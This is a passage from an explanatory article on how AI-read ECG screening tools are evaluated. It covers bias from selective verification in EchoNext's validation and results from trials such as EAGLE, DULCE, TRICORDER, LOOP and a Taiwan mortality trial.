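where *v* is the share of people with the disease who had a scan, *s*₁ is the tool's sensitivity in them and *s*₀ its sensitivity in the rest. The records supply *s*₁ but neither *v* nor *s*₀.

More data from patients already sent for an echocardiogram would not correct the bias from selective verification. The FDA's summary gives a 95% interval of 73.2% to 74.1% for EchoNext's sensitivity, but that interval allows only for chance, and all 102,219 patients had been sent for the scan. External validation would not correct the bias either if doctors at the other hospitals choose patients for scans in much the same way. The summary recalculates PPV for populations with less disease. At a prevalence of 5%, for instance, the PPV for a leaking valve would be 16.0% instead of 42.2%. But this calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay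 the same, which selective verification puts in doubt.

By contrast, the tool may well raise fewer false alarms among healthy people whom no doctor would refer, because patients whose scans found no structural disease often had some other reason for an abnormal ECG.

Examiners can introduce further selection by leaving fields in the echocardiogram report blank. EchoNext's developers count a blank field as absence of that disease. This was reasonable at their own hospitals, where examiners almost always completed the fields, but in the Boston data, examiners had graded aortic valve leaks in only a minority of patients. Otabor and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.730 for this disease when they counted the blanks as healthy and 0.634 when they left those patients out, and they regard the two figures as bounds. Counting the blanks as healthy adds many patients whom the model easily scores as low-risk,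 while leaving them out keeps mostly patients whose examiner had a reason to grade the valve.

### Estimating the cases that the records lack

The most direct remedy is to scan a random sample of the people whom the tool did not flag. The sample has to be large because disease is uncommon in this group. In the invented example, suppose 9,000 people had neither a scan nor a flag, and the 40 missed cases are among them. A random sample of 900 would contain about four cases, but could easily contain two or seven by chance. Researchers who multiplied by ten would then estimate 20 or 70 missed cases instead of 40. Even if they had also scanned every flagged person, they would estimate sensitivity at 86% or 73%.

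Weighting by the chance of referral needs no new scans. Each scanned patient with the disease stands in for similar people who were not scanned, so someone with a one-in-three chance of a scan counts three times. If *e*ᵢ is patient *i*'s chance of having a scan, and *f*ᵢ is 1 if the tool flagged that patient and 0 otherwise, the weighted estimate is

sensitivity = Σ(*f*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ) / Σ(1 / *e*ᵢ),

summed over the scanned patients with the disease.

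Suppose 150 of the 300 people in the example have symptoms. Doctors scan all of them, and the tool flags all of them. The other 150 have no symptoms. Doctors scan 50 of these, and the tool flags 30 of the 50. The unweighted sensitivity is 180/200, or 90%. Giving people with symptoms a weight of 1 and people without symptoms a weight of 3 yields (150 + 90) / (150 + 150), or 80%, which is the correct sensitivity.

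This works only if the records contain whatever led doctors to order a scan. If a doctor heard a faint murmur but did not record it, the calculation will treat that patient as typical of people who had no murmur. It also fails for people whom doctors almost never refer. A scanned patient who had a 1% chance of being scanned would count as 100 people, and nobody in the data represents a group with no chance of a scan.

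Prospective recruitment avoids both problems, because researchers can enrol people without a referral and give them all the same tests. The SCAN study is recruiting this way for another AI reading of the ECG. Clinical Trials Finder's *A study of electrocardiogram and focused cardiac ultrasound* specifies adults with no medical reason for an echocardiogram, and excludes anyone who has had one in the past year or has known structural disease. Tundra Space's *Integrating Electrocardiogram and Focused Cardiac Ultrasound for Enhanced Cardiac Disease Screening* lists 10,500 planned participants and an April 2025 start. Participants must accept an electronic invitation, so they will still differ somewhat from everyone a hospital might screen.

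### A silent trial and the emergency department study

In a silent trial, the developers ran EchoNext for eight months on nearly 85,000 patients who were having an ECG and had no earlier echocardiogram. It flagged 9% of them, more than 7,500 people, as high-risk. In the FDA's test, it flagged about a quarter of the patients without structural disease, so the silent trial must have used a higher threshold, included people with much healthier ECGs, or both.

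Over the following year, 55% of the flagged patients had a first echocardiogram, for reasons unrelated to the flag. Nearly three-quarters of those scans showed structural disease, about twice the usual rate for a first echocardiogram. EchoNext can therefore rank patients who have never had a scan, at least among those whom doctors later decide to refer.

NewYork-Presbyterian estimates that scanning all the flagged patients might have led to about 2,000 more diagnoses. This assumes that disease was as common in the flagged patients doctors did not scan as in those they did scan. The doctors did not know the scores, so they presumably chose patients with symptoms or other signs, and disease was probably less common among the rest. If it was half as common, the estimate would drop to about 1,000. The trial also cannot establish the model's sensitivity, because nobody systematically scanned the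 roughly 77,000 unflagged patients.

A trial in emergency departments is meant to show what happens when staff act on the flags. Under the plan Daniels describes, an alert in the patient's electronic record leads to a referral to an existing tele-paramedicine programme. That programme, rather than emergency staff, arranges the echocardiogram and any cardiology appointments after the patient goes home. The setting suits the trial because many people with undiagnosed structural disease rely on emergency departments for most of their care.

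NewYork-Presbyterian announced in July 2025 that the trial had begun in eight departments, and Physics World's *Deep-learning model outperforms cardiologists in identifying hidden heart disease* (2025) gave its end date as 2026. FindATrial's *Using AI to find hidden structural heart problems from ECGs*, which reproduces the federal grant record, puts the number of departments at six and listed the project as active in May 2026. No results have appeared yet. The grant record describes follow-up scans only for flagged patients, so the trial may not show how many cases EchoNext misses.

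In HEART-AI, a randomised trial in Montreal, clinicians see EchoNext's scores for some patients and not for others. The trial aims to help doctors decide who needs a scan first and to shorten the time to diagnosis, according to the trial directory Syfrah. The trial was enrolling by invitation in May 2026, according to Tundra Space's *Harnessing ECG Artificial Intelligence for Rapid Treatment and Accurate Identification of Structural*.

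### Choosing whom to screen from health records

Hospitals could also reduce false alarms by running such a tool on fewer people. *TARGET-AI*, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, describes a system in which one model picks out patients who are likely to have structural disease and a second model reads only those patients' ECGs. The first model was trained on 118 million coded events from the health records of 159,322 people, and the second on 754,533 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms.

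The researchers tested the system on 5,198 people whom doctors had referred for a first echocardiogram. Compared with reading everyone's ECG, the two stages together reduced false positives by a median of 87.8% across the diseases. Part of any such reduction is automatic, since a patient whose ECG the tool never reads cannot produce a false positive. Choosing half the patients at random would halve the false positives, but it would also halve the number of cases found. Random selection would therefore lower the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, whereas selecting patients by their health records raised it by a median of 0.25.

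All 5,198 patients had a referral, so this test has the same weakness as EchoNext's. The second test is more informative because its 33,518 volunteers, from the UK Biobank research project, had an ECG and a heart MRI as part of the research. False positives fell by 61.7%, and the paper reports that sensitivity was preserved. This smaller reduction is probably closer to what a screening programme could expect, although UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than the general population. People who rarely see a doctor have few events in their records, and a system of this kind could miss them for that reason alone.

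### Using a negative result to defer a scan

According to Otabor and colleagues, Poterucha and colleagues distinguish two uses for EchoNext. It can be a safety net, prompting a scan for someone who would not otherwise have had one, or a gatekeeper, helping decide whether a patient gets a scan at all. A missed case does more harm when the tool is a gatekeeper, because the mistake can deny the patient a scan that would have found the disease. Someone missed by a safety net is usually no worse off than without the tool.

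Selective verification is much less of a problem for a gatekeeper, because it is meant for patients whom doctors have already referred, and those are the patients in the archive. *Prediction of normal echocardiograms from 12-lead electrocardiograms* (Arends, Ahmetagic and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, built with records from two Dutch hospitals. A neural network estimates the probability of each of nine abnormalities from the ECG, and a second model combines these probabilities with age and sex to estimate how likely the echocardiogram is to be abnormal. The researchers set the threshold to give 95% sensitivity on the development data.

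They then tested it on 4,024 outpatients, 20.3% of whom had significant structural disease. Sensitivity was again 95%, but specificity was only 35%. The model would have deferred 1,130 echocardiograms (28.1%) and missed 41 significant cases, or one for every 28 scans deferred. None of the 41 was severe, but the true rate of severe cases among deferred scans could still be as high as about one in 380 (the upper 95% confidence limit). The nine abnormalities leave out thickened heart muscle and fluid around the heart, so the 41 do not include patients who had only those conditions.

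Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what would happen to the 41 patients without a scan, which a retrospective analysis cannot show. Some would return with worse symptoms and be scanned a few months later, with little harm done. EchoNext's clearance does not permit this use. In the FDA's test, about 15% of the patients EchoNext did not flag at its threshold had structural disease.

A trial planned at Seoul National University Hospital would directly compare outcomes between patients who all have an echocardiogram, as in ordinary care, and patients who have one only if an AI reading of their ECG predicts an abnormality. It plans to enrol 1,724 people with atrial fibrillation who have a medical reason for an echocardiogram but no known or suspected structural heart disease (Syfrah, 2026). The main measure is the time to a first serious event: death, a stroke or other clot, hospital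 admission for worsening heart failure or a coronary emergency, or serious harm from heart-rhythm drugs. The trial had not begun recruiting in March 2026 and should finish at the end of 2030.

It is a non-inferiority trial, which means the investigators aim to show that the AI group does not fare worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. For example, if the margin were a 30% higher event rate, the trial would pass with an estimate of 5% higher and an interval from 14% lower to 28% higher. It would not pass if the interval reached 35% higher, even with the same estimate.

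Such a trial can pass too easily if the two groups receive similar care. Patients with an abnormal prediction have an echocardiogram in both groups, and the investigators may order one for anyone whose symptoms get worse. If the AI ruled out 28% of patients, as in the Dutch data, only about 240 of some 860 people in the AI group would start without a scan. Harm to those 240 could be hard to detect in the group's average.

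## EAGLE and other primary care trials: whether a correct flag changes care

A flag helps a patient only if it leads to a scan the patient would not otherwise have had. Stored records cannot show whether that would happen, because every scan in them took place before anyone ran the tool. Mayo's device flagged 84.5% of low ejection fraction cases at four US health systems. It would have had the same sensitivity if doctors had ignored every flag, or if they had already planned to scan the same patients.

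Researchers call the number of new diagnoses per person tested the diagnostic yield. Among flagged patients who go on to have a scan, it is a product:

yield = P(flag) × P(scan ∣ flag) × P(disease ∣ flag and scan).

Retrospective evaluation can estimate how many people a tool will flag and, roughly, how many of them have the disease. How many flagged people will get a follow-up scan depends on clinicians, patients and the supply of scans, so retrospective evaluation cannot estimate it. Doctors also scan some of these patients without any alert, so researchers need a comparison group to measure what the alert adds.

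### Why these trials randomise teams or practices

If a trial randomised individual patients, the same doctor would receive alerts for some and not for others. An alert about one patient might remind the doctor to consider heart failure in a patient in the comparison group. Care in the two groups would become more alike, and the trial would underestimate the tool's effect. To limit this contamination, researchers use cluster randomisation, which assigns all of a team's or practice's patients to the same arm. *HI-PLUS*, a German trial of heart failure care, randomises cardiology practices for this reason. Cluster randomisation also suits changes that are hard to make for one patient at a time, such as training staff or putting a new device in every consulting room.

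Randomizing teams instead of individual patients makes the result less precise, because patients of one team share the same doctors and habits. This is the same design effect that arises with repeated ECGs from one patient, but here patients are grouped by team. Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the largest of these trials, EAGLE, from 22,641 patients to an effective 12,216, a design effect of 1.85. With an average of 189 patients per team, that implies a correlation between patients of only about 0.005, which was enough to reduce the trial's effective size by almost half.

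### How EAGLE delivered its alerts

EAGLE tested an early version of Mayo's algorithm at 45 clinics and hospitals in Minnesota and Wisconsin. According to *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), the researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams. In the alert arm, 181 clinicians had access to the AI's results, and the other 177 provided usual care. Over eight months, 22,641 adults without known heart failure had an ECG in routine care.

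The researchers ran the algorithm on every patient's ECG but hid the results from clinicians in the usual-care arm. They could therefore compare flagged patients whose clinicians received an alert with flagged patients whose clinicians did not.

The EAGLE team spent four months designing the report with practising clinicians, according to *Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening* (Yao, McCoy and colleagues, 2019). A negative report required no action, and a positive one suggested an echocardiogram. Security, regulatory and technical obstacles forced the team to send alerts by email, outside the patient's electronic record, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* (Barry, Zhu and colleagues, 2022). The full report was in the record, but clinicians rarely opened it. Clinicians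 who neither ordered an echocardiogram nor gave a reason for not ordering one received reminders.

### From flag to scan to diagnosis

The main outcome was a new diagnosis of an ejection fraction of 50% or lower within 90 days of the ECG. This is a looser cutoff than the 35% or 40% in Mayo's accuracy studies. Thao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, give the counts needed to follow patients through each step:

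| | Alert arm | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with an ECG | 11,573 | 11,068 |
| Had an echocardiogram | 2,222 (19.2%) | 2,017 (18.2%) |
| New diagnosis, ejection fraction 50% or lower | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Flagged by the tool | 692 | 664 |
| Flagged and had an echocardiogram | 343 (49.6%) | 253 (38.1%) |
| Flagged and diagnosed, 50% or lower | about 135 (19.5%) | about 96 (14.5%) |
| Flagged and diagnosed, 40% or lower | 78 | 56 |

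(For the last figure, Thao and colleagues print 70, which appears to be the total for the whole usual-care arm. Their percentage gives 56.)

The alert raised the share of flagged patients who had an echocardiogram by 11.5 percentage points and the share who received a diagnosis by 5.0 points, or one extra diagnosis for every 20 flagged patients. Echocardiogram use across all patients barely changed, because the tool flagged only 6% of them.

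Half the flagged patients in the alert arm still had no scan. If low ejection fraction was as common among those 349 people as among the flagged patients who were scanned, clinicians missed about as many cases as they found. They probably missed fewer, because they had good reasons to skip some of the scans.

A diagnosis usually led to treatment. Thao and colleagues report that 95.3% of patients received at least one prescription and 91.3% received a beta-blocker, a standard heart failure drug. Most of the drop-off in care therefore occurred between the flag and the scan.

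Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* reports an overall gain of five new diagnoses per 1,000 people screened. The odds ratio was 1.32. The trial's abstract gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.01 to 1.61, but *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues, 2025) gives the lower limit as 1.08, which fits the published P value of 0.007. With 1.6% of patients diagnosed under usual care, an interval of 1.08 to 1.61 means about one to ten more diagnoses per 1,000.

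Only about three of the five came from patients the tool had flagged. The other two came from unflagged patients, whose clinicians had received no alert. Those two could be due to chance, or taking part in the trial could have made clinicians think of heart failure more often. Three per 1,000 may therefore be a better estimate of the alerts' effect.

The trial also counted diagnoses for only 90 days. Doctors in the usual-care arm may have later found some of the patients they had missed, so part of the gain may be earlier diagnoses rather than additional ones.

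Thao and colleagues estimated that the programme would cost $27,858 per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life weighted by the patient's health), well below their limit of $100,000. They estimated an average gain of 0.0139 quality-adjusted life years per person screened, or about five days in full health. This estimate comes from a model that combines the diagnoses in EAGLE with the benefits of treatment in other studies, because EAGLE did not measure the gain itself. The model assumes that the AI analysis adds $50 to the cost of an ECG.

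### Clinicians who acted and clinicians who did not

Clinicians in the alert arm differed widely in how often they followed the tool's recommendations. Cardiovascular Business reports that the researchers defined "high adopters" as clinicians who ordered an echocardiogram at least 64.3% of the time when the tool recommended one. Mayo Clinic's *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool are more likely to diagnose* reports that high adopters were twice as likely as low adopters to diagnose low ejection fraction.

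Part of this difference arises because clinicians who order more scans will find more disease. High adopters also tended to have less experience with medically complex patients, but they did not differ significantly from low adopters in age, sex, years in practice or number of patients. Clinicians who treat complex patients may have more reasons to decide against a scan. The trial did not randomise clinicians to follow or ignore alerts, so the comparison can't show how many more cases low adopters would have found by following them.

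Barry and colleagues interviewed 29 clinicians from the five teams that had followed the alerts most often and the five that had followed them least. Neither the interviewers nor the clinicians knew which group each team was in. The two groups raised much the same issues, so a general dislike of AI is unlikely to explain why some teams followed the alerts less often.

Some clinicians had medical reasons for not ordering an echocardiogram. One "started almost disregarding" the alerts after receiving a few for patients with known heart disease. Another had a flagged patient with end-stage liver failure. Patients with cancer might have more urgent problems than a weak heart without symptoms, and some patients had already had an echocardiogram. A follow-up rate below 100% therefore reflects good judgement as well as missed opportunities, and EAGLE's figures do not distinguish between them.

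Other obstacles came from how the hospital had organised the screening, and better accuracy would not have removed them. The emails did not coincide with appointments, so clinicians had to call patients to explain an unexpected result, which one described as "an extra half an hour phone call". Every alert went to the patient's primary care clinician, even when an emergency doctor had ordered the ECG, and some did not know whether they were responsible for following it up. Many had not read the training material or could not remember where to find the report.

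### A similar trial for liver disease

Mayo researchers used almost the same design in DULCE, a trial of ECG screening for advanced chronic liver disease. The disease scars the liver and often causes no symptoms until a late stage. Olofson, Lennon and colleagues explain in *Detection of Undiagnosed Liver Cirrhosis via Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiogram (DULCE)* that cirrhosis, or severe scarring, also changes the heart and its ECG. They trained a network on ECGs from 12,930 patients with cirrhosis and 64,577 without it. The network had an AUROC of 0.858 in an internal test.

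During the trial, staff ran the model every Monday on the past week's ECGs and emailed clinicians in the alert arm on Tuesday. The email recommended a test for liver scarring if the patient's age, weight or other risk factors made one appropriate. Rural clinics had no suitable scanner, so the researchers suggested a blood test that was available everywhere.

The trial included 248 clinicians in 98 teams. Simonetto and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine*, and Boateng and Duong (2026), in *Listening to the Heart to Identify Liver Fibrosis*, summarise the diagnoses made within 180 days:

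| New diagnosis | Alert arm | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced disease, all patients | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Advanced disease, flagged patients | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Any scarring, all patients | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Any scarring, flagged patients | 8.4% | 1.1% |

Mayo Clinic reports 11,513 patients, whereas Boateng and Duong report 15,596, with 8,034 in the alert arm and 7,562 in usual care. With Boateng and Duong's arm sizes, there would be about 80 diagnoses of advanced disease with alerts and 38 without. Dividing Mayo's total in the same proportion gives about 59 and 28. By either count, the alerts led to about five extra diagnoses per 1,000 people. The odds ratio was 2.09 (95% interval 1.22 to 3.55).

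Unlike in EAGLE, the whole gain came from flagged patients, which is strong evidence that the alerts caused it. But the model flagged more than 17% of patients, nearly three times EAGLE's share, and clinicians made one extra diagnosis of advanced disease for every 30 flagged patients. Olofson and colleagues estimate that 2% to 5% of the general population has undetected advanced scarring. If the trial's patients were similar, at least half of those with the disease still had no diagnosis.

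The trial's reference standard is also weaker than EAGLE's. It counted a result in the advanced range on a blood test or scan as a diagnosis, without requiring a biopsy. Boateng and Duong warn that such tests can misclassify patients near the cutoff. The alerts prompted more testing, which produces more false diagnoses as well as true ones, so correct diagnoses may have increased by less than the trial reported.

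Boateng and Duong also report that clinicians did not always follow the alerts, and that about 96% of the patients were white. Mayo plans to follow the newly diagnosed patients for two years. The follow-up will show what happens to them, but not what would have happened if doctors had found the disease later.

### TRICORDER: a device that doctors seldom used

In EAGLE and DULCE, the tool analyzed ECGs that clinicians had already ordered, whereas the British trial TRICORDER tested a device that clinicians had to pick up and use. The device, a stethoscope with electrodes and a microphone, records 15 seconds of heart sounds and a single-lead ECG. Three algorithms then check the recordings for an ejection fraction of 40% or lower, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. The stethoscope's maker, Eko, had licensed Mayo's low ejection fraction algorithm for handheld devices.

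In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomised 205 primary care practices, 96 to receive the stethoscope (701,933 registered patients) and 109 to provide usual care (851,242 patients). The main measure was new heart failure diagnoses in patients' records over 12 months.

The main analysis was by intention to treat, which counts all patients in the arm their practice was assigned to, whether or not anyone used the device on them. The rate of heart failure diagnoses in the stethoscope arm was 0.94 times the rate in usual care (95% interval 0.86 to 1.02). Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not increase significantly either.

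Clinicians recorded only 12,725 examinations with the device, so they used it on fewer than 2% of the registered patients. The trial was designed to detect a 22% rise in heart failure diagnoses, according to its 2025 protocol, also by Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues. For a rise of that size, the device would have had to add about 300 diagnoses, or one for roughly every 40 examinations, which is a very high yield to expect of any screening test.

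Use also declined during the year. Kelshiker, one of the lead researchers, explains in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that the device added steps to routine care and did not connect well with electronic records. Pillay reports in *the algorithm is not enough* that clinicians ranked better integration with those records above financial incentives as a way to increase use.

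**Patients who were actually examined.** A second analysis gave a very different picture. The researchers compared patients examined with the AI stethoscope with similar patients from usual-care practices:

| New diagnosis | Rate ratio, examined patients against matched patients | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 2.33 | 1.28 to 4.26 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 3.45 | 2.24 to 5.32 |
| Valve disease | 1.92 | 1.09 to 3.40 |

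The BBC and the *Guardian* had reported these results as a success in August 2025, after a conference presentation. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out that the trial had already finished by then, and that the later paper differed only in its choice of analysis. On whether the device helps the people examined, he writes, "we no longer really have randomised evidence".

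The trial randomised practices, but doctors chose which patients to examine. Doctors are more likely to use a stethoscope on breathless patients, who are also more likely to have heart failure. Suppose doctors diagnose heart failure within a year in 5% of breathless patients and 0.5% of others, and the device has no effect. If half the examined patients are breathless, 2.75% of the examined group will be diagnosed. If only a tenth of the comparison patients are breathless, 0.95% of that group will be. The device would appear to multiply diagnoses by 2.9.

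As in BEAGLE, matching could balance only the characteristics in patients' records. Lumley notes that comparison patients must have had a face-to-face appointment, but not necessarily an examination with an ordinary stethoscope. The researchers could also link only about half the examined patients to their medical records, and those patients may differ from the rest.

The randomised result puts a rough limit on how much the device could have helped. Even the upper end of the interval, a ratio of 1.02, corresponds to only about 29 extra heart failure diagnoses from the 12,725 examinations. If the examined patients' usual diagnosis rate was average, about two per 1,000, a true ratio of 2.33 would have added about 34 diagnoses, which is close to that limit. If their usual rate was five times the average, it would have added about 170 and raised the overall ratio to 1.12, well above the interval.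 Doctors probably examined people at higher risk than average, so 2.33 is probably too high. This calculation assumes that the device did not affect the care of patients whom doctors did not examine with it.

An English trial of atrial fibrillation screening, described by Hadida Barzilai and colleagues, produced a similar gap. An algorithm used health records to select high-risk patients, whom the researchers then invited for testing. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm in 5.63% of the high-risk patients assigned to screening and 4.93% of those in usual care, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the patients who had the test, the figure was 9.41%. This higher figure has the same weakness as TRICORDER's, because it leaves out patients who were assigned to screening but not tested.

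None of this shows that the stethoscope's algorithms are inaccurate. Hinze describes a separate study in which the AI stethoscope detected 12 of 13 cases of significant valve disease with audible signs, compared with six for an ordinary stethoscope. But trained study coordinators, not family doctors, operated the AI device. Such a study can measure what the device detects when used properly, but not how often a busy doctor will use it.

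### The tool's part and the health system's part

In EAGLE, the tool identified the patients in whom a scan was most likely to find disease. Assuming every diagnosis came from an echocardiogram, clinicians in the alert arm found a low ejection fraction in 39% of the flagged patients they scanned and about 6% of the unflagged ones. In usual care, where nobody saw the flags, the figures were 38% and 5%. These rates were similar in both arms, so the alert worked by getting more flagged patients scanned.

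The alert increased scans more in some settings than in others. Thao and colleagues report that among outpatients, it raised the share of flagged patients who had a scan from 30.5% to 49.2%. The increase was smaller across the whole trial, which included hospital and emergency patients, because more of the flagged patients had a scan even without the alert. The same tool would therefore add less at a hospital that already scans most high-risk patients.

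The same kind of alert can also increase diagnoses without increasing the number of echocardiograms. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, a trial of 13,631 inpatients in Taiwan, doctors newly diagnosed low ejection fraction in 1.5% of patients with the AI and 1.1% without it, though about 17% of patients in each group had an echocardiogram. Bollmann and colleagues explain that the alerts mainly led doctors to consult cardiologists about high-risk patients, which directed the scans towards people more likely to need them. This depends on cardiologists being available, as they were at this academic hospital.

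Ahmed and colleagues pooled EAGLE, the Taiwanese trial and a smaller trial in pregnant and postpartum women in Nigeria, and found that AI screening increased diagnoses of low ejection fraction by 36% (95% interval 12% to 64%). The three results were statistically consistent, even though the health systems were very different. This consistency makes it more likely that such alerts can increase diagnoses elsewhere, but a hospital without enough staff or scanners to follow up the alerts should not expect the average gain.

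In Britain, a family doctor who suspects heart failure normally orders a blood test, and the result determines how urgently the patient gets a scan and a specialist appointment. According to the TRICORDER protocol, only 10% of patients complete this process within the target times. A more accurate stethoscope would not shorten the wait, and could lengthen it if more patients were flagged and referred for the same scans and appointments.

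Newer trials are testing AI tools in different workflows. In DAISEA-ECG, which began recruiting in September 2025, primary care clinicians open the AI's reading through a button in the patient's electronic record, according to *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*. The software recommends a referral when the ECG is abnormal. Mayo Clinic's *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study Of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software* describes another cluster-randomised trial of screening for low ejection fraction in outpatients. The trial begins with a feasibility phase, before the researchers measure the software's effect on diagnoses.

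## The Taiwan mortality trial: whether patients live longer

Most randomised trials of AI-read ECGs, including EAGLE, counted diagnoses or steps in care. They don't answer the most important question, whether screening helps patients live longer, because screening can produce many more diagnoses without extending anyone's life. A hospital trial in Taiwan addressed that question by counting deaths.

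### How early diagnosis can mislead

Suppose a man will die of heart disease at 75 whatever his doctors do. If they diagnose it at 73, when he becomes breathless, he survives two years after the diagnosis, but if screening finds it at 68, he survives seven. If every patient were like him, screening would raise five-year survival from 0% to 100% without delaying any deaths. The five years between the two diagnoses are called the lead time.

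Screening also finds slow disease more easily than fast disease. If 100 people a year develop a slow form of a disease, which an ECG can detect for eight years before symptoms appear, then 800 people have detectable slow disease on any given day. If another 100 a year develop a fast form, detectable for two years, then 200 people have detectable fast disease. A single round of screening would therefore find four slow cases for every fast one, although the two forms develop equally often. Because of this distortion, called length bias, patients found by screening would live longer than other patients even if treatment did nothing.

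Overdiagnosis is the detection of disease so slow or mild that it would never have caused harm. Patients with such disease cannot benefit from treatment but can suffer its side effects, and because they do well, they make screening look successful.

A randomised trial avoids these errors if it counts deaths or strokes among everyone in each arm, diagnosed or not, from the day of assignment.

### LOOP: many more diagnoses, no clear drop in strokes

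The LOOP trial tested screening for atrial fibrillation in this way, using continuous monitoring instead of an AI tool. Svendsen, Diederichsen and colleagues (2021), in *Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke*, randomly assigned 6,004 Danes aged 70 to 90 to a loop recorder or usual care. None had known atrial fibrillation, but all had another risk factor for stroke, such as high blood pressure. The recorder sits under the skin of the chest and monitors the heart's rhythm around the clock. If it detected an episode of at least six minutes, the researchers recommended an anticoagulant. They followed participants for a median of more than five years:

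| | Loop recorder (1,501) | Usual care (4,503) | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation diagnosed | 31.8% | 12.2% | 3.17 (2.81 to 3.59) |
| Started an anticoagulant | 29.7% | 13.1% | 2.72 (2.41 to 3.08) |
| Stroke, or a clot blocking another artery | 4.5% | 5.6% | 0.80 (0.61 to 1.05) |
| Major bleeding | 4.3% | 3.5% | 1.26 (0.95 to 1.69) |
| Death from any cause | 11.2% | 11.3% | 1.00 (0.84 to 1.19) |

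The hazard ratio compares event rates in the two arms, so 0.80 means a 20% lower rate. For every 1,000 people, monitoring led to 196 more diagnoses and 165 more people starting anticoagulants. The monitored group also had 11 fewer strokes or clots and 9 more major bleeds per 1,000, but chance could explain either difference.

The title of the European Society of Cardiology's *Continuous heart rhythm monitoring and treatment if indicated does not prevent stroke* (2021) overstates the result, because the confidence interval includes a reduction in strokes or clots of up to 39%. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 35% reduction. By the standard approximation, they needed about 840 strokes or clots to detect a 20% reduction reliably, but they recorded 318. If the measured difference is real, screening 62 people would prevent one stroke or clot over six years.

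Anticoagulants are highly effective at preventing strokes in patients diagnosed with atrial fibrillation in the usual way. The loop recorder found a milder form. *Atrial fibrillation burden and oral anticoagulation*, a 2026 review, notes that most episodes in LOOP were brief, and Svendsen and colleagues cite a registry study in which stroke risk rose significantly with episodes longer than 23.5 hours. *Severity and Etiology of Incident Stroke in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation*, a later analysis of LOOP, found that relatively few strokes came from clots formed in the heart, the kind that anticoagulants for atrial fibrillation are meant to prevent. It also found no significant reduction in disabling or fatal strokes.

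Some of the extra diagnoses in the monitored arm were probably overdiagnosis, but others were made earlier than they would have been in usual care. Half of the diagnoses in usual care came more than three years into the trial, compared with about a tenth in the monitored arm, so the gap between the arms was still narrowing.

Screening might work better in people at higher risk. The American College of Cardiology's *Atrial Fibrillation Detected by Continuous ECG Monitoring Using Implantable Loop Recorder* (2021) describes a later analysis of participants with above-median blood levels of NT-proBNP, a sign of strain on the heart. Among them, monitoring lowered the rate of strokes and clots by 40% (95% interval 10% to 60%). The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so another trial would need to confirm the result.

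A larger Swedish trial, STROKESTOP, searched less intensively. *Screening for atrial fibrillation* (Svennberg and Braunschweig, 2021) describes how the trial randomised 28,768 people aged 75 or 76 to be invited for screening or not. About half of those invited accepted, and they recorded a short ECG twice a day for two weeks. According to Svendsen and colleagues, the combined rate of strokes, clots, serious bleeding and deaths was 4% lower in the invited group (hazard ratio 0.96, 95% interval 0.92 to 1.00). Short recordings mostly catch people who spend much of their time in atrial fibrillation, so the trial may have found fewer but more dangerous cases.

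### How the Taiwan trial worked

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients at two hospitals. The patients were in emergency or inpatient departments and had a mean age of 61. Their reasons for having an ECG ranged from routine checks before surgery to suspected heart disease. The researchers randomised individual patients, 8,001 to the AI arm and 7,964 to usual care, according to their conference abstract, *Applying an artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiographic system for reducing mortality*. The same physician could therefore have patients in both arms.

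The model predicted the risk of death rather than a particular disease. When it rated a patient in the AI arm as high risk, the attending physician received a smartphone message within minutes. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, the message contained a warning of high mortality risk, the request "Please intensively attend to patient's conditions", and a link to the ECG and the prediction. For low-risk patients in this arm, physicians received no message but could look up the AI report in the electronic record.

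The alert did not recommend any specific test or treatment. Chin Lin, the lead researcher, told Merschel (2023), in *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*, that the team asked doctors to take high-risk alerts seriously and choose the care themselves. The model also scored patients in the usual-care arm, but *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives* notes that their physicians saw the results only after the trial. The researchers could therefore compare flagged patients in both arms:

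| | AI alerts | Usual care | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died within 90 days, all patients | 3.6% | 4.3% | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
| Flagged as high risk | 8.9% | 8.6% | – |
| Died within 90 days, flagged patients | 16% | 23% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90) |
| Died of heart disease, flagged patients | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.56) |

These percentages imply about 288 deaths in the AI arm and 342 in usual care, or about one fewer death per 140 patients. The upper limit of the interval is 0.99, just below 1, which would mean no effect.

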